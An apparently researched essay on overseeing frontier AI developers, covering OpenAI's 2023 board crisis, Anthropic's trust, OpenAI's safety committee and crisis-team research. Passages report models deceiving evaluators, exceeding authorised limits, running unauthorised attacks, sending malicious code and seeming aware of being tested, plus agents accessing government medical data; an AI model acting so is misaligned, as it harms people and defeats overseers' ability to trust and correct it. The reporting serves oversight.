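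The drawback of overlapping terms is that a body too friendly with management changes slowly, and its longer-serving members may teach newcomers the same habits. Nobody in these studies assigned committees to different schedules, so the case for overlapping terms rests on arithmetic and on research into engineers. Anthropic's trustees could adopt overlapping terms by agreeing when each will leave.

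### Staff, safety researchers and outside evaluators

A permanent staff could maintain relationships that part-time members have no time for. One full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, as much as 20 trustees who each spend two hours a week in meetings. She could learn which engineer can suspend a test and whom to call at a regulator, and retain that knowledge after several members had left. Emergency nurses similarly teach new residents informal procedures, though that is only indirect evidence for a committee's staff.

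The body would have to choose its own staff, pay them from a budget that managers can't cut, and decide whether to dismiss them. Otherwise the staff would be another group of company employees. Even independent staff can become too close to the managers they deal with every day, and the body's members may come to rely on the staff as uncritically as they once relied on management. Members should therefore still hear some evidence firsthand.

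Direct lines to safety researchers are one way to do so. The strongest evidence for them concerns directors with ties to executives below the chief executive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Directors’ Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (2019) reports that boards with such directors were more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance, whereas researchers found the opposite for ties to the chief executive. The ties to other executives were more valuable when the connected directors had more influence on the board, and in companies that outsiders found hard to understand. Frontier AI developers are among the hardest companies for outsiders to understand.

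However, a senior executive may pass on bad news because he wants the chief executive's job, a motive that safety researchers don't have. Researchers may also share the company's optimism, own its stock, or fear for their jobs if they speak frankly, especially since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

A committee could reduce the risk to individuals by meeting a different group of researchers every month, so that talking to overseers becomes a normal part of the work and no one stands out for doing it. At two hours a month, the meetings would take each member 24 hours a year. Members would have to resist investigating every complaint themselves, because the labs deal with far more potential incidents than a part-time body could examine. They would learn more by asking the researchers what worried them most and whether management had heard about it.

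Regular contact with regulators and outside evaluators gives overseers information from people who don't work for the company. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share listing documents that the company will accept embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who assess its models from inside the company. If these evaluators could brief the trust and the board's safety committee directly, overseers could compare their account of a model with the company's. The research on isolated engineering groups gives some reason to expect better decisions as a result, though it doesn't test this arrangement.

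A quarterly call would take a few hours a year and let both sides find out whom to reach in an emergency. The greater risks are to confidentiality and independence. A company will not want its overseers to pass on trade secrets or details of an unrepaired security flaw, and a regulator who becomes friendly with a company's overseers may be slower to investigate them if they fail. One shared contact is a poor substitute for a link between institutions. Christiano knows both OpenAI's committee and CAISI, but because he is recused, the two bodies would still need other people who know one another well enough to call.

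## The view that power and information matter more than acquaintance

In Christiano's case a formal rule, his recusal, matters more than who knows whom, and some observers think this is true of oversight in general. On this view, overseers succeed if they can find out what is happening and have enough power that nobody can safely defy them. Four strangers with good information and real power could overrule a chief executive who would defeat four old colleagues without them.

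Stokel-Walker distinguishes the legal right to intervene in an AI company from actually intervening. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, argues that a board needs authority to pause a release, money to sustain the delay, and consequences for managers who bypass the rules. None of these depends on how well the board's members know one another.

The best-documented test is OpenAI's attempt to replace Sam Altman in November 2023. Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival developer, claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission. The jury sided with Altman on Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but it did not decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

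### Directors who had served together for years

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other four voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, who later joined the safety committee; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

McCauley joined the board in November 2018 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026) and Toner in 2021 (Fortune, 2023). D'Angelo joined in 2018, and Sutskever was a director by early 2019. The three pairs without Toner had therefore served together for nearly five years, and the three pairs with her for about two. The six pairs averaged roughly three and a half years, compared with 17 months on OpenAI's current safety committee and about five months on Anthropic's trust.

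Long service together apparently did not make these four a strong group, but they may not have done much work together. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had not interacted often with Toner or McCauley in 2023. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met, and Toner did not attend every meeting in person. If the board met quarterly, which is only a guess, the average pair had shared about 14 meetings, while Anthropic's trustees may already have shared 23.

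They did not always trust one another either. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought that publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. A month later he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

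### The 52-page memo

The directors' complaints had built up over years. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied. She also said the directors learned on Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2024). She repeated this at the trial and added that she was used to the board "not being ... informed about things" (Daily Journal).

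Some of the complaints concerned safety reviews. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

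Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. He then shared his concerns with the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

Sutskever put together a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another, and a separate memo criticising Brockman. He sent the Altman memo only to the outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He believed that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, Altman would find a way to "make them disappear".

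Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo also relied on her for events she had not witnessed. For Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, Sutskever used what Murati said she had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and did not check it with Lightcap. He also repeated her account of a dispute over the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model without speaking to Jason Kwon, an executive who was involved. He later realised that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed the review, and he still didn't know whether the model had gone through it.

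Murati herself could give better evidence on that dispute. In her deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered no when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. The directors spoke to Murati before they acted, so they heard some of the evidence firsthand.

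The memo suggested other people the directors could talk to. Sutskever did not know whether they had done so and recalled no discussion of it. He said it had not occurred to him to speak to several of the people the memo named. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors had a reason to be cautious, since each extra conversation made it more likely that Altman would find out, but their secrecy also kept them from testing the case for their plan.

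### From the dismissal to the reversal

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

The directors announced the decision on Friday in a post on OpenAI's website, which said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as a director. Altman testified that he was completely shocked when the directors told him. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Altman warned them a blog post would cause chaos and that they replied it was too late to stop the post. It gave no examples of what he had done, so employees and outsiders had to guess. McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had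 been "an evil coup".

Over the weekend the directors discussed a proposal to merge with Anthropic and have it take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, and they then spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the others as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

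OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think these qualified.

By Sunday the directors were discussing Altman's return while looking for someone to replace him. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. Altman told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to an arrangement, but that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected it. Murati told him the board was convinced he had to go. Altman asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati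 with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch, and released a statement standing by their decision. Murati told Nadella that she would not sign it.

Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied much of its computing power. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees to work under Altman. The offer made it much easier for them to threaten to leave, because they could expect to have jobs with the same colleagues and leader.

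The employees' letter, which appeared on Monday 20 November, threatened mass resignations and criticised how the directors had dismissed Altman and then replaced Murati. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed. By Field's count, more than 750 employees eventually joined them. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, more than 700 of about 770 signed. On either count, at least nine in ten employees were threatening to leave. Toner later accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her agree to bring Altman back.

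On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman did not immediately regain everything he had lost, as he returned to the board only in March 2024. But the board had also lost people who knew about AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was concerned the new members lacked similar experience.

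### OpenAI's and Altman's account

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings (OODA Loop, 2024).

According to OpenAI's summary, the directors acted within their broad discretion, and their public statement accurately gave their reasons. They thought removing Altman would ease management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company. But they acted on a shortened timetable, without giving key stakeholders notice, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

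The committee that hired WilmerHale consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. They had some reason to prefer a finding that left the settlement intact, but Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. WilmerHale also criticised both sides, which makes its findings more credible than a simple defence of Altman would be.

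Altman disputes much of the case against him. At the trial he denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and called himself honest and trustworthy, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In an earlier interview quoted by California Insider, he said that the board had the legal ability to dismiss him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But at a conference in June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned. Both could be true, because a board can have good grounds for dismissing a chief executive and still be unable to do it without wrecking the company.

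WilmerHale and Toner agree that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of a particular danger from AI. But some of the statements they distrusted were about safety reviews, and a board that can't trust its chief executive's account of such reviews will struggle to oversee the company's models.

### How the directors did on the four tests

The directors heard about ChatGPT's launch when the public did. They got a fuller picture of how Altman ran the company only later, from two senior insiders, Sutskever and Murati. Without those two, they might never have had enough evidence to act.

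The directors did not meet the standard for a reasoned decision. They could explain their choice, but they had not heard from Altman, who could best have answered the complaints, or apparently from many of the witnesses the memo suggested. They also misjudged what would follow. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". No deadline forced the directors to act that Thursday, so they could have spent longer on the evidence and on a plan for the following week, although waiting would have increased the risk of a leak.

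They clearly had the authority to dismiss Altman. They could not make the dismissal hold, and within days Sutskever was supporting Altman's return.

### What each view can make of the episode

The episode counts against the view that near-strangers are the main problem, because these four had served together for years. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and when a lawyer asked in what, he answered "in board matters". This supports the view only partly, because inexperience in the job is different from unfamiliarity with one another, and even close colleagues may not know how to replace a famous founder.

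A better argument for this view is that the directors misjudged one another. They discovered in the middle of the crisis that they disagreed about merging with Anthropic and about whether to let the company collapse. If they had argued through a few hard cases beforehand, they might have known how much damage each was willing to accept. Quarterly meetings would have given them little chance to do this, so the case is more evidence against the value of long service than against the value of knowing one another well.

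Inexperience in board matters fits better with the view that clear roles can make up for unfamiliarity. The directors seem to have had no agreed plan for who would explain the decision to employees or deal with Microsoft. Murati's role was also unclear. According to Field, she had told the directors that she didn't want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner testified that Murati didn't see her own pivotal part in legitimising it, and was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising "that she was the wind". Each side was waiting for the other to win over the staff, and they could have discovered this by talking it through before Friday.

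Those who worry about capture can point to the year Sutskever spent waiting for Altman's friends to leave the board, which fits research finding that directors with ties to a chief executive are slower to dismiss him. Sutskever was also the only one of the four directors who worked at OpenAI, and the only one who signed the employees' letter. He said he had not been worried about losing his shares, so money may not explain his change of mind. But distance from the company was also a disadvantage, because the outside directors needed the employees to believe them, and most employees probably knew Altman far better than they knew Toner or McCauley.

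The view that power and information matter most explains the outcome best. The directors could choose a new chief executive, but they could not make hundreds of people work for him, and Microsoft offered those people jobs. The directors also had a great deal of evidence that employees had not seen, but they published so little of it that Altman and Brockman were able to give their account first.

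However, power and acquaintance overlap in this case, because Altman's power came largely from the loyalty of people who had worked with him. If Murati had publicly explained her part in the dismissal, some of them might have hesitated to sign the letter. The directors' weakest relationships were with the employees and Microsoft, and more meetings among the four directors would not have strengthened those. A single case can't show how much each factor contributed, but this one suggests that a board planning to overrule a popular chief executive should first find out who would support it.

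### Could Anthropic's trust make a decision hold?

Anthropic's trust, like OpenAI's old board, has impressive powers on paper, because it fills a majority of the seats on Anthropic's board. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to the prospectus that Stokel-Walker describes, but they can't use those votes to replace the four directors the trust appoints.

Shareholders might instead try to change the trust itself. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Stokel-Walker describes the structure in the 2026 prospectus as very hard to alter, because several parties would have to agree. If a supermajority vote is still possible and the founders' 50.1% counts in it, the other shareholders could not win it without them.

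The founders could not win it alone either. For a threshold of *T* per cent, they would need this share of the other shareholders' votes:

(*T* − 50.1) ÷ 49.9

| Threshold | Share of other shareholders' votes the founders would need |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

The founders' votes would therefore protect the trust from impatient investors as long as the founders supported it. If the founders and the trust disagreed, the other shareholders would decide, many of whom would have bought their shares hoping for a profit. A vote would probably take weeks to arrange, so it could not reverse a decision within the first days of a lab crisis. But trustees who expected to lose the vote might give in before it was held.

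The trust also needs someone to enforce its rights if the company ignores them. Sharma reports that, to enforce the trust agreement, an outside shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of a defined class of voting shares continuously for a year, and must keep that stake until any lawsuit ends. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' special share can also enforce the agreement. In a dispute with management, the trustees would probably have to go to court themselves. A court case could easily outlast the crisis, and part-time trustees would need their own lawyers from the first day.

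Financial pressure could discourage directors from delaying a launch even if everyone accepted the trust's authority. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills and customer commitments that would continue during it. Directors will find it hard to order a delay that would cause a financial crisis. Anthropic became a public company in November 2026, so its directors would also have to watch the share price react.

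None of these rules would stop Anthropic's employees from doing what OpenAI's did. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the staff could threaten to follow him to another company. OpenAI's employees seem to have kept some of their power since 2023. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages to describe a confrontation that the employees won.

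### OpenAI's committee and the shelving of Astra

The power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a firmer basis than it did at first. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay launches in 2024. In October 2025 the company wrote a power to halt releases into its memorandum with California's attorney general. This should make it harder for OpenAI to overrule the committee quietly, because the committee, unlike the directors of 2023, has a public official with a reason to object on its side.

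A halt to a release should also be easier to enforce than a dismissal. The committee would be asking employees to wait, not to accept a new leader, and some of those who worked on the model might share the committee's concerns. But the company would lose revenue, and users could move to a competitor in the meantime.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the obvious case to examine, provides little evidence about whether the committee can prevail. OpenAI presented the decision to shelve the model as its own. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company had "chosen" not to release it, and Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". Under OpenAI's rules, the final decision would ordinarily belong to Altman or someone he designated. It is unclear whether the committee took part, and no public account shows that it ordered the company to stop.

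Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised limits and whether it accurately reported its actions. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI therefore accepted a real setback, although it planned to build later versions on the same underlying model.

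The committee may have influenced the decision without giving an order. If managers expected it to block the release, they had a good reason to withdraw the model first. But they may equally have decided without thinking about the committee. A clearer test of its power would be a case where the chief executive wanted to release a model and the committee did not.

An even harder decision concerned GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model already available to customers. On the day news of its successor broke, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. According to Jackson, it created fake identities to deceive software developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. It is unclear whether the committee considered restricting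 the model.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Overseers can use their power only if they know when it is needed. In 2023, OpenAI's directors depended on senior people willing to tell them about the chief executive. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

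OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and defended the firings in an internal memo and a public statement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It based its decision on an internal investigation and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

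*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three fired researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. The three also published a letter saying they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

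Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including unrepaired security flaws. A company could reasonably dismiss someone who carelessly shared such secrets, but it could also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of a critic.

The dismissals could make other researchers more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. Colleagues know that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs, but may not know exactly which act led to the dismissals. Some will tell outsiders less, and some may also become warier of the company's own overseers. The Safety and Security Committee could reduce this uncertainty by examining the investigation, hearing from the three researchers, and telling employees what they may safely report and to whom. It is unclear whether it has done any of this.

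Overseers have good reason not to rely on management to pass on bad news. Jackson reports that OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell officials that its agents had gained access to Australian government medical data. A committee that hears only from managers could face a similar delay.

OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors since the new board announced its reforms in March 2024. A hotline protects the person who reports a problem, but the people who receive an anonymous report may have no easy way to ask how its author knows. They would need to ask because a report can include claims made at second or third hand, as Sutskever's memo did. Sutskever was a director, so he could at least discuss his concerns with the rest of the board. A researcher with similar worries today would have to trust either the hotline or a committee whose members she may never have met.

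## Whether findings about crews apply to boards in an unfamiliar crisis

Most of what researchers know about familiar teams comes from studies of pilots, surgeons, nurses and engineers, and it may not apply to an oversight body for two reasons. Crews have usually trained for the kind of emergency they face, but a lab crisis may be unlike anything its overseers have seen. Crews also carry out a task together, while a board listens, argues and votes, then relies on others to act.

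How much these differences matter depends on which of the four views one holds. If the problem is that members barely know each other, a new kind of emergency could make acquaintance more valuable, because members have no procedure to fall back on. If clear roles are enough, they should help strangers handle a new emergency too, provided someone foresaw which roles it would need. People who worry about capture can reply that pilots, unlike board members, don't have to judge anyone. People who stress power and information would expect a board that can't enforce its decisions to fail in any crisis.

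### Patient surges and the early pandemic

*Teams in Crisis* (Organization Science, October 2025) is the most direct test of whether familiarity still helps when an emergency is new. The researchers studied a large emergency department with several sites. They used records of which staff treated which patients to map who had worked with whom, and from this measured how familiar the members of each patient's care team were with one another. They also examined how long the clinicians took to make decisions.

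The researchers compared two kinds of crisis. A *low-uncertainty crisis* is an emergency of a known kind, in this case a surge of severely ill patients. Staff have too much to do, but they know what each patient needs. A *high-uncertainty crisis* is an emergency in which both the nature of the problem and the right response are unclear, in this case the early Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers also examined uncertainty about individual patients, which can be high even on an ordinary day.

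Teams whose members knew each other better consistently decided faster, especially in crises. But the benefit was significantly weaker when uncertainty was high, in crises and normal times alike. The researchers conclude that teams in very uncertain or novel situations can't rely solely on their shared experience, and that managers need to balance familiarity against adaptability when they assign staff.

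A lab crisis can combine pressure with novelty. In this hospital, familiarity helped more under pressure and less under uncertainty. Having old colleagues on the committee would therefore be especially useful in a security breach of a well-understood kind, and less useful if a model were behaving in a way nobody could explain. Even then they would have some advantage, because uncertainty reduced the benefit of familiarity without making it harmful, so these results give no reason to prefer strangers.

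The early pandemic differed from a patient surge in other ways besides uncertainty. Staff worked in protective equipment, hospitals rearranged their departments, and many people with other illnesses stayed away. Any of these changes could have weakened the benefit of familiarity, but they probably don't explain all of the weakening, because the researchers also found it outside a crisis when patients' cases were uncertain.

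Decision time is also a less useful measure when a problem is new. In a surge, a quick decision usually gets a patient into treatment or a bed sooner. In the first weeks of a new disease, a team might decide quickly because it has mistaken the disease for one it knows. Overseers could make the same mistake about a model. Even the smaller benefit of familiarity found under uncertainty may therefore overstate how much it would improve their judgment.

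### When expectations stop matching events

Research on firefighters suggests why novelty might weaken the benefit. *Putting out the Fires* (Rico, Antino and colleagues, 2025) studied 350 firefighters in Chile, in 46 teams, on real emergency missions. The more an event disrupted a team's usual work, the less the team's understanding of what was happening matched what its training and experience had led it to expect.

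Teams could recover by switching from silent coordination to *explicit coordination*, saying aloud who will do what and passing on new information. When expectations and events didn't match, teams that coordinated explicitly saved more property and more lives. The researchers found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment with simulated firefighting teams, so the result is less likely to be due to something peculiar to the real missions.

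Knowing each other well especially helps people coordinate without talking. If a new situation makes it unsafe to act on shared expectations, old colleagues have to talk things through much as strangers do. They still have some advantages, such as knowing whom to ask, which would explain why familiarity is less useful under uncertainty but still helps.

Overseers rarely coordinate silently, so losing that ability would hurt them less than it would hurt firefighters. Their greater risk is failing to notice that events no longer match what they expect. After GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, OpenAI's safety committee might expect the next alarming test result to mean another deceptive model. If someone inside the company had tampered with the test, members could spend a day discussing the model before anyone asked about the test.

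Rico and colleagues also found that very rigid procedures made teams less sensitive to changes in the situation. *The most rigid crisis protocols tend to be the least efficient*, a press release from Rico's university in Madrid, UC3M, reports that teams that enforce rules rigidly tend to respond automatically when they should be reconsidering. This counts against the view that clear roles can make up for unfamiliarity, because strangers depend on roles and procedures more than old colleagues do. But Rico objects only to following protocols without question. A committee could keep its five crisis roles and ask the member who argues against the company to also challenge the committee's own understanding of the emergency.

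### When old routines do harm

In one study of esports (competitive video gaming), some kinds of shared experience made teams worse. Clement and Balachandran (2026), in *Roadmap or Compass?*, studied professional players who were randomly assigned to temporary teams. Some had worked together before and others had not. Because the assignment was random, the results can't simply reflect good teams staying together. The game also changed unexpectedly from time to time, so the researchers could compare familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

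Clement and Balachandran distinguished shared experience in *tightly coupled* roles, where players depended heavily on each other's moves, from shared experience in *loosely coupled* roles, where they depended on each other less. Both kinds can help teammates communicate, but players in tightly coupled roles also develop joint routines, which they may keep following after the game has changed.

| Teammates' earlier experience together | In a familiar game | After an unexpected change |
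|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled roles | Better performance | Worse performance |
| Loosely coupled roles | Slightly better performance | Much better performance |

Several earlier studies predicted that a temporary team in an unfamiliar environment would benefit especially from members who had worked together, but the evidence did not support this. *Roadmap or Compass?* suggests that this was because the tests mixed the two kinds of experience. The same mixing might explain the hospital results. If some staff had worked in tight routines and others more loosely, the harm from the routines could have reduced the average benefit. This is a guess, since the hospital researchers did not make this distinction when they measured familiarity.

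Overseers' shared experience is probably loosely coupled, since trustees who question executives and then vote don't depend on each other's timing as a surgeon and a nurse do. If so, the esports results suggest that regular contact would help members most in an unfamiliar crisis.

However, a committee can also settle into a rigid routine. Suppose a safety committee has reviewed ten releases, and each time one member checked the test results, another checked the security plan, and the chair confirmed that both members were satisfied. The eleventh review would go smoothly. But if a model copied itself to computers outside the company, the same members might ask for the same documents and find that none of them covered the problem.

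A bad routine could also last longer on a committee than in a game. A player who loses with an old tactic can try another in the next match. Overseers may never find out whether a model they approved was as safe as they thought, so they have fewer chances to discover that their usual questions are the wrong ones.

### Falling back on habit under threat

People may cling to routines even more when they feel threatened. In 1981 the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that a threat to vital interests makes individuals, groups and organisations more rigid, an effect they called *threat rigidity*. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* explains that people under threat pay attention to fewer things and use fewer channels of information, while control moves up the hierarchy to fewer people. Both changes push the group towards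 the response it has learned best.

Falling back on learned responses is sometimes correct. A crew with a fire on board should do what it has practised. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* (2014) notes that learned responses can be effective, but that rigidity often does harm when a threat is large, unforeseen and new.

OpenAI's directors showed two of these signs in 2023, since only four people controlled the decision and they heard few witnesses. But their fear of a leak could also explain this, so their behaviour is weak evidence for the theory.

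The theory doesn't settle how a group of near-strangers would respond to a threat, because a new group has no well-learned response of its own. Each member might fall back on the habits of her profession. A lawyer may try to limit what the company admits in writing, a general may restrict who knows, and a central banker may concentrate on keeping the public calm. These habits could balance one another if members argue about them. They could also reinforce one another, since all three would tend to delay telling a victim such as Hugging Face.

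The evidence for threat rigidity is uneven. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton built their argument from earlier research and collected no new data. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) reviewed later work and still called for research on which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions. Overseers have good reason to watch for narrowing attention, but nobody can say how likely it is on a committee that has days to decide and faces no physical danger.

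*Shedding Light on Team Adaptation* (Georganta, Stracke and colleagues, 2022) reports two laboratory experiments, with 144 teams, on whether adapting to one surprise prepares a team for the next. Teams with experience of adapting did no better than teams without it. The researchers suggest that working together gives teams the resources to adapt, whether or not the earlier work involved surprises. If that holds for committees, ordinary meetings help prepare members for a new crisis even when nothing surprising happens in them.

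The experiments are weaker evidence about individual veterans such as Adam D'Angelo, who went through OpenAI's crisis in 2023, or Ben Bernanke, who went through the financial crisis of 2008. Each has joined or stayed on a body whose other members did not share that experience with him. Both men may have learned how quickly events move in a crisis and how often early reports are wrong, which a short laboratory task can hardly teach.

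### Asking before deciding

How a chair runs the discussion can matter more than usual in a new emergency. In *Participative or Directive Leadership Behaviors for Decision-Making in Crisis Management Teams?*, Post, De Smet and colleagues (2022) put 216 students, two-thirds of them from a Belgian military academy, into teams of three. One student led the team as fire commander, and the others played a police officer and a chemical specialist. Each member had information the others needed.

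After two practice rounds, every team responded to four simulated fires, with up to ten minutes for each. Two were much like the practice rounds, and the other two contained surprises, such as far more chemicals than usual or more fires than the team could put out. The researchers told half the leaders to be *directive*, taking charge and giving orders, and the other half to be *participative*, asking for ideas and information. They scored each decision from 0 to 100 by how close its costs came to the lowest possible.

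The better style depended on whether the emergency was familiar. The researchers gave directive leadership the value −1 and participative leadership the value +1, so the difference between the two is twice the estimated effect:

- Unfamiliar fires: 2 × (−1.07 + 6.00) = 9.9 points in favour of participative leaders
- Familiar fires: 2 × (−1.07 − 6.00) = −14.1 points, which favours directive leaders

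Directive leaders also saved their teams about 80 seconds in familiar emergencies, but they were not clearly faster in unfamiliar ones. A chair who gave orders in an unfamiliar lab crisis might therefore make the board less accurate without saving much time.

The two groups of leaders behaved less differently than their instructions suggest. Independent observers rated them only about a quarter of a point apart on a five-point scale, and team members did not notice any difference in how much their leaders invited ideas. Perhaps asking for ideas slightly more often has a large effect. But the researchers had also chosen each team's leader by picking the student who most preferred the assigned style, so some other trait of these students may have contributed to the results. Post and colleagues suggest that the findings may extend to boards of directors, for instance when a drug company faces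 a product recall, though they tested only students.

Uitdewilligen and Waller (2018), in *Information sharing and decision‐making in multidisciplinary crisis management teams*, studied more experienced people at the Port of Rotterdam. They recorded 12 crisis teams of skilled professionals from different disciplines during a simulation. According to Psych Safety's summary, the simulation lasted about three hours and involved a large traffic accident with casualties and leaking chemicals. Fire, police and medical officers each knew part of what had happened.

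The teams went through three phases: setting the shape of the meeting, sharing information, and making decisions. The teams that trainers rated highly spent longer on the first two phases and decided faster. When somebody in these teams offered an interpretation, another member was much more likely to respond with their own, and this happened nearly three times as often during the decision-making phase. The total amount of information sharing did not distinguish good teams from poor ones.

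One member of an oversight body might say that a test result suggests the model is hiding what it can do. If another replies that the same result could come from a badly designed test, the group has two explanations to compare. If the second member instead reports another fact, or the chair moves on to the next item, the group may keep the first explanation only because nobody offered another.

Even the good teams each made only two or three statements about what might happen next during the decision-making phase, and none before it. OpenAI's directors in 2023 similarly failed to foresee how employees would respond. A chair could correct for this by asking every member, before the vote, what they expect the company, its staff and its customers to do the next morning.

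The study had only twelve teams, which the researchers divided into two groups by trainers' ratings, and the trainers may have preferred orderly meetings whether or not the decisions were better. Still, the result fits the student experiment and the firefighter research, which also support talking through an unclear situation before acting. *Does Member Familiarity Help or Hinder Innovation?* reports that groups of strangers produced more innovative results when they coordinated through dialogue. Near-strangers can talk a situation through at their first meeting, and overseers with hours or days to decide have more time for it than a fire commander does.

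### How a board differs from a crew

*Cognition and Corporate Governance*, a 1999 paper by Daniel Forbes and Frances Milliken, describes boards as large, elite groups that meet only occasionally to handle complex problems. Directors don't carry out their own decisions, so a board produces only judgment. This makes boards especially vulnerable to the problems that keep groups from using all that their members could contribute.

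Forbes and Milliken thought that how well a board does its job depends largely on whether its members put in effort, disagree about the substance of the problem, and use the knowledge that individual directors bring. Their effort depends on what they expect of one another. Using individual directors' knowledge is close to what other researchers call transactive memory.

Forbes and Milliken expected directors who had served together longer to make better use of one another's knowledge but to disagree less. They also expected closeness among directors to help a board up to a point and then to hurt it, though less so if the directors disagreed about the work. They based these predictions on earlier research and did not test them.

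If they were right, the findings about surgeons and pilots cover only part of what matters to a board, because a surgical team usually doesn't need to argue about whether to operate.

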